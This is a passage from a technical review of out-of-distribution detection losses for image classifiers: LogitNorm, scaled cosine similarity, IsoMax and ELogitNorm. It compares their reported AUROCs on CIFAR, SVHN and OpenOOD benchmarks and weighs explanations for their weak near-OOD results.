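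The gains vary widely between OOD sets. For the CIFAR-100 network, MSP rose by 13.9 points on SVHN, 4.6 on Textures and 1.5 on Places365. The paper's six OOD sets include neither CIFAR dataset, so it does not test the near-OOD pair.

### Scaled cosine similarity

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* had removed length from the class scores three years earlier. It divides both the features h and the class weights w_k by their lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. Because cosines cannot exceed 1, the softmax would be too flat for training, so the network multiplies them by a scale s that it computes from the same features:

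p_k = exp(s cos θ_k) / Σ_j exp(s cos θ_j)

s = exp(BN(w_s · h + b_s))

Batch normalisation (BN) rescales the values in a batch of images to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scaling and shift. At test time, the detector discards s and uses the largest cosine as its score. LogitNorm does the reverse, ignoring the logit vector's length in training but letting it influence the score at test time.

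An ablation with resized Tiny ImageNet photographs as the OOD set shows how much depends on the scale. All networks in this table use weight decay on every layer, and the values are AUROCs in per cent:

| Class scores | Scale | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | none | 89.22 | 76.59 |
| Ordinary logits | predicted | 95.74 | 88.70 |
| Cosines | 16 | 94.09 | 82.76 |
| Cosines | 32 | 96.53 | 89.02 |
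| Cosines | 64 | 87.06 | 95.66 |
| Cosines | 128 | 62.02 | 94.82 |
| Cosines | predicted | 95.16 | 91.30 |

The best fixed scale is 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100, and a poor choice can lower AUROC by more than 30 points. Having the network predict the scale removes the need to choose one. Adding a predicted scale s to ordinary logits, without any cosines, brings most of the improvement. This is probably because the network can raise its confidence on easy images by increasing s, so the logits themselves don't have to grow as much.

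### IsoMax

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the dot product with a distance. Each class has a learned point in feature space, its prototype c_k, and the logit is the negative distance from the features to that point, multiplied by a constant E during training:

z_k = −E ‖h − c_k‖

E is 10 during training and is removed at test time. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from its own class and distance 2 from each of the other nine. In training, the logits are −10 for its own class and −20 for the others, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.9996. Without E, the logits are −1 and −2, and the probability is 0.23. So the network can reach a low loss while the distances stay small, and its test-time probabilities are spread out. The detection score is the negative entropy of all the probabilities, which is high when one class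 dominates.

Distance-based logits also limit the effect of feature length. By the triangle inequality, an image's distances to two prototypes can differ by no more than the distance between those prototypes. Moving the features farther out therefore cannot widen the gap between two logits without limit, as it can in the ordinary ReLU classifiers that Hein and colleagues analysed. The network can still widen the gaps by moving the prototypes apart, but weight decay pulls them together.

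Macêdo and colleagues say the method needs no tuning because AUROC hardly changes for values of E above 10. They found that plateau from detection results on OOD sets, so OOD data partly informed the choice of E. When they combined a constant scale with cosines instead of distances, accuracy dropped and detection was poor or unstable. This is consistent with the large swings in the cosine table.

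Adding label smoothing to IsoMax lowered its average AUROC in all six combinations of network and training set. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average fell from 97.3% to 80.8%. With ordinary softmax training, label smoothing raised the average in four of the six combinations.

### Results on the same pairs

The table compares the three losses. Each cell gives two AUROCs in per cent, first for MSP after ordinary training and then for the new loss with its own score. A dash means the paper does not report the pair for that network.

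| Loss and network | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm, WRN-40-2 | 93.5 → 98.5 | 78.6 → 92.5 | – |
| LogitNorm, ResNet-34 | 89.8 → 99.0 | – | – |
| LogitNorm, DenseNet | 91.1 → 96.8 | – | – |
| Scaled cosine, WRN-28-10 | 94.4 → 99.5 | 79.8 → 97.5 | – |
| Scaled cosine, DenseNet | 90.3 → 99.1 | 77.4 → 96.9 | – |
| IsoMax, ResNet-34 | 91.6 → 97.1 | 71.3 → 85.3 | 89.8 → 98.0 |
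| IsoMax, DenseNet | 86.5 → 96.7 | 80.1 → 88.8 | 96.5 → 98.5 |

Every loss improves on MSP for every pair. Scaled cosine similarity has the highest AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, five points above LogitNorm. Smaller differences between papers mean little, since the reported AUROC of the same baseline on a DenseNet ranges from 86.5% to 91.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Scaled cosine similarity also loses the most accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the reported accuracies for the other two losses are close to those of ordinary training. None of the three papers includes CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 in its main results.

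### The OpenOOD check

Zhang and colleagues trained LogitNorm networks for OpenOOD v1.5 and tested them on the near-OOD groups as well. The benchmark and the LogitNorm paper share an author, Yixuan Li, so this check is not fully independent of the method's inventors. The near-group figure for CIFAR-100 also appears in Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, whose LogitNorm averages match OpenOOD's to the last digit and are therefore not a second measurement. These are AUROCs in per cent for ResNet-18 networks:

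| Training and score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| Cross-entropy, maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 81.05 | 79.7 |
| LogitNorm, MSP | 92.33 | 96.74 | 78.47 | 81.53 |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm gains 4.3 points on the near group and 6.0 on the far group. These gains are large compared with its standard deviations over three runs, which are 0.08 and 0.06 points.

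On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm scores 1.8 points below ordinary training on the near group, a drop much larger than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.11 points. On the far group it gains 3.8 points over MSP, but the standard deviation is 1.26 points, about twenty times that on CIFAR-10. Its gain over the maximum logit of an ordinary network is only 1.8 points, and with this much variation, three runs are too few to establish a gain of that size. Someone with a trained CIFAR-100 network might therefore get about half of LogitNorm's far-group benefit by replacing MSP with the maximum logit, and do better than LogitNorm on the near group.

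As on CIFAR-100, LogitNorm lowers near-group AUROC on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, from 83.34% with ordinary training to 82.66%, and on ImageNet-1K from 76.02% to 74.62%. It raises far-group AUROC on these two datasets by 2.9 and 6.3 points, respectively. Of the four training sets, CIFAR-10 is the only one where LogitNorm improves detection of near-OOD images.

OpenOOD's main table does not include scaled cosine similarity or IsoMax. The closest method it lists is Generalized ODIN, which also computes its logits by dividing a class score by a quantity learned from the features. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC is 89.12% on the near group and 95.51% on the far group. For CIFAR-100, it is 85.67% on the far group, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points. These results support the claim that this family of losses improves far-OOD detection, but not the AUROCs of 97% and above that the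 scaled-cosine paper reports.

### Proposed reasons for the difference

Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm makes the features collapse in two ways. First, the features vary along fewer directions than after ordinary training, so they may lose information that would help separate images. Second, they argue that dividing by the length of the logits amounts to dividing by the length of the features, which encourages the features to gather near the origin.

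The second argument relies on a proof that the length of the logits, ignoring the biases, stays between two multiples of the feature length, but the lower limit cannot hold for every feature vector. With 512 features and ten classes, many feature vectors of any length are perpendicular to all ten weight vectors, so their logits are zero before the biases are added. Ding and colleagues find that the two lengths are roughly proportional in trained networks, so the argument may still be a fair approximation for real images.

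A more serious difficulty is that they demonstrate both kinds of collapse on CIFAR-10, where LogitNorm works very well. A score that depends on length even benefits when unfamiliar images lie near the origin. Collapse could still do more damage with a hundred classes, because separating them takes more directions, but someone would need to compare the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 spectra to support that.

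Lower accuracy explains at most part of the drop in near-OOD AUROC. In OpenOOD, networks trained with LogitNorm classify 76.34% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 77.25% after ordinary training. That difference would lower AUROC by about 0.4 points according to the earlier illustration, or about one point according to the trend across Lee and Kang's architectures.

The temperature τ is another possible cause. Wei and colleagues chose it using random noise as the validation set. Noise resembles far-OOD images more than near-OOD ones, so a τ that separates noise well may not work well for photographs of unfamiliar animals.

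### ELogitNorm

The successor that Ding and colleagues propose, ELogitNorm, needs no τ. It divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the decision boundaries, the places where the top class ties with another class:

D = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ_{k≠top} (z_top − z_k) / ‖w_top − w_k‖

If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, D is proportional to the full LogitGap. Suppose the top logit leads two others by 6 and 8 and the weight vectors are 2 apart. The distances to the boundaries are then 3 and 4, so D is 3.5. Dividing the gaps by D gives 1.7 and 2.3, which average 2, the distance between the weight vectors.

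Doubling the features doubles both the gaps and D, so the loss stays the same. Doubling the weights doubles the gaps but leaves D unchanged, so the loss of a correctly classified image falls. ELogitNorm therefore removes the incentive to lengthen the features but not the weights, so weight decay has to limit the weights. The distance between the weight vectors plays the role of 1/τ.

With MSP as the score, the AUROCs on the individual pairs are as follows, in per cent:

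| Training | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.19 | 91.46 | 78.47 | 78.42 |
| ELogitNorm | 91.05 | 98.31 | 76.00 | 88.56 |

Like LogitNorm, ELogitNorm raises AUROC in every comparison except CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where AUROC falls by 2.5 points. ELogitNorm has no temperature τ and spreads its features over more directions than LogitNorm does, so neither a badly chosen temperature nor feature collapse can fully explain the drop.

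ELogitNorm does better than LogitNorm on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 79.68% on the near group and 84.51% on the far group. On CIFAR-10 the two score almost the same. Ding and colleagues list a near-group average of 92.89% for ELogitNorm, but their results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet average 92.41%, less than 0.1 points above LogitNorm.

Two digit sets, MNIST and SVHN, account for 90% of the far-group gain on CIFAR-100. AUROC rises by 14.2 points on MNIST and 10.1 on SVHN, but by only 1.9 on Places365 and 0.8 on Textures. Digits share few features with the hundred training classes, so their logits may be short once training no longer rewards longer logits. CIFAR-10 dogs and trucks share many features with CIFAR-100 wolves and pickup trucks, and may get logits as long as those of CIFAR-100 images. Measuring the average logit length of CIFAR-10 images in CIFAR-100 networks trained with each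 loss would test this conjecture.

The trade-off is larger for scores closer to energy. With ReAct, which clips large feature values before computing the energy, ELogitNorm raises AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 83.01% to 90.19% but lowers it against CIFAR-10 from 78.65% to 73.80%. With nearest-neighbour distance, AUROC hardly changes, going from 84.15% to 83.89% against SVHN and from 77.02% to 77.11% against CIFAR-10. On these networks, ELogitNorm therefore affects detection from logits much more than detection from distances between features.
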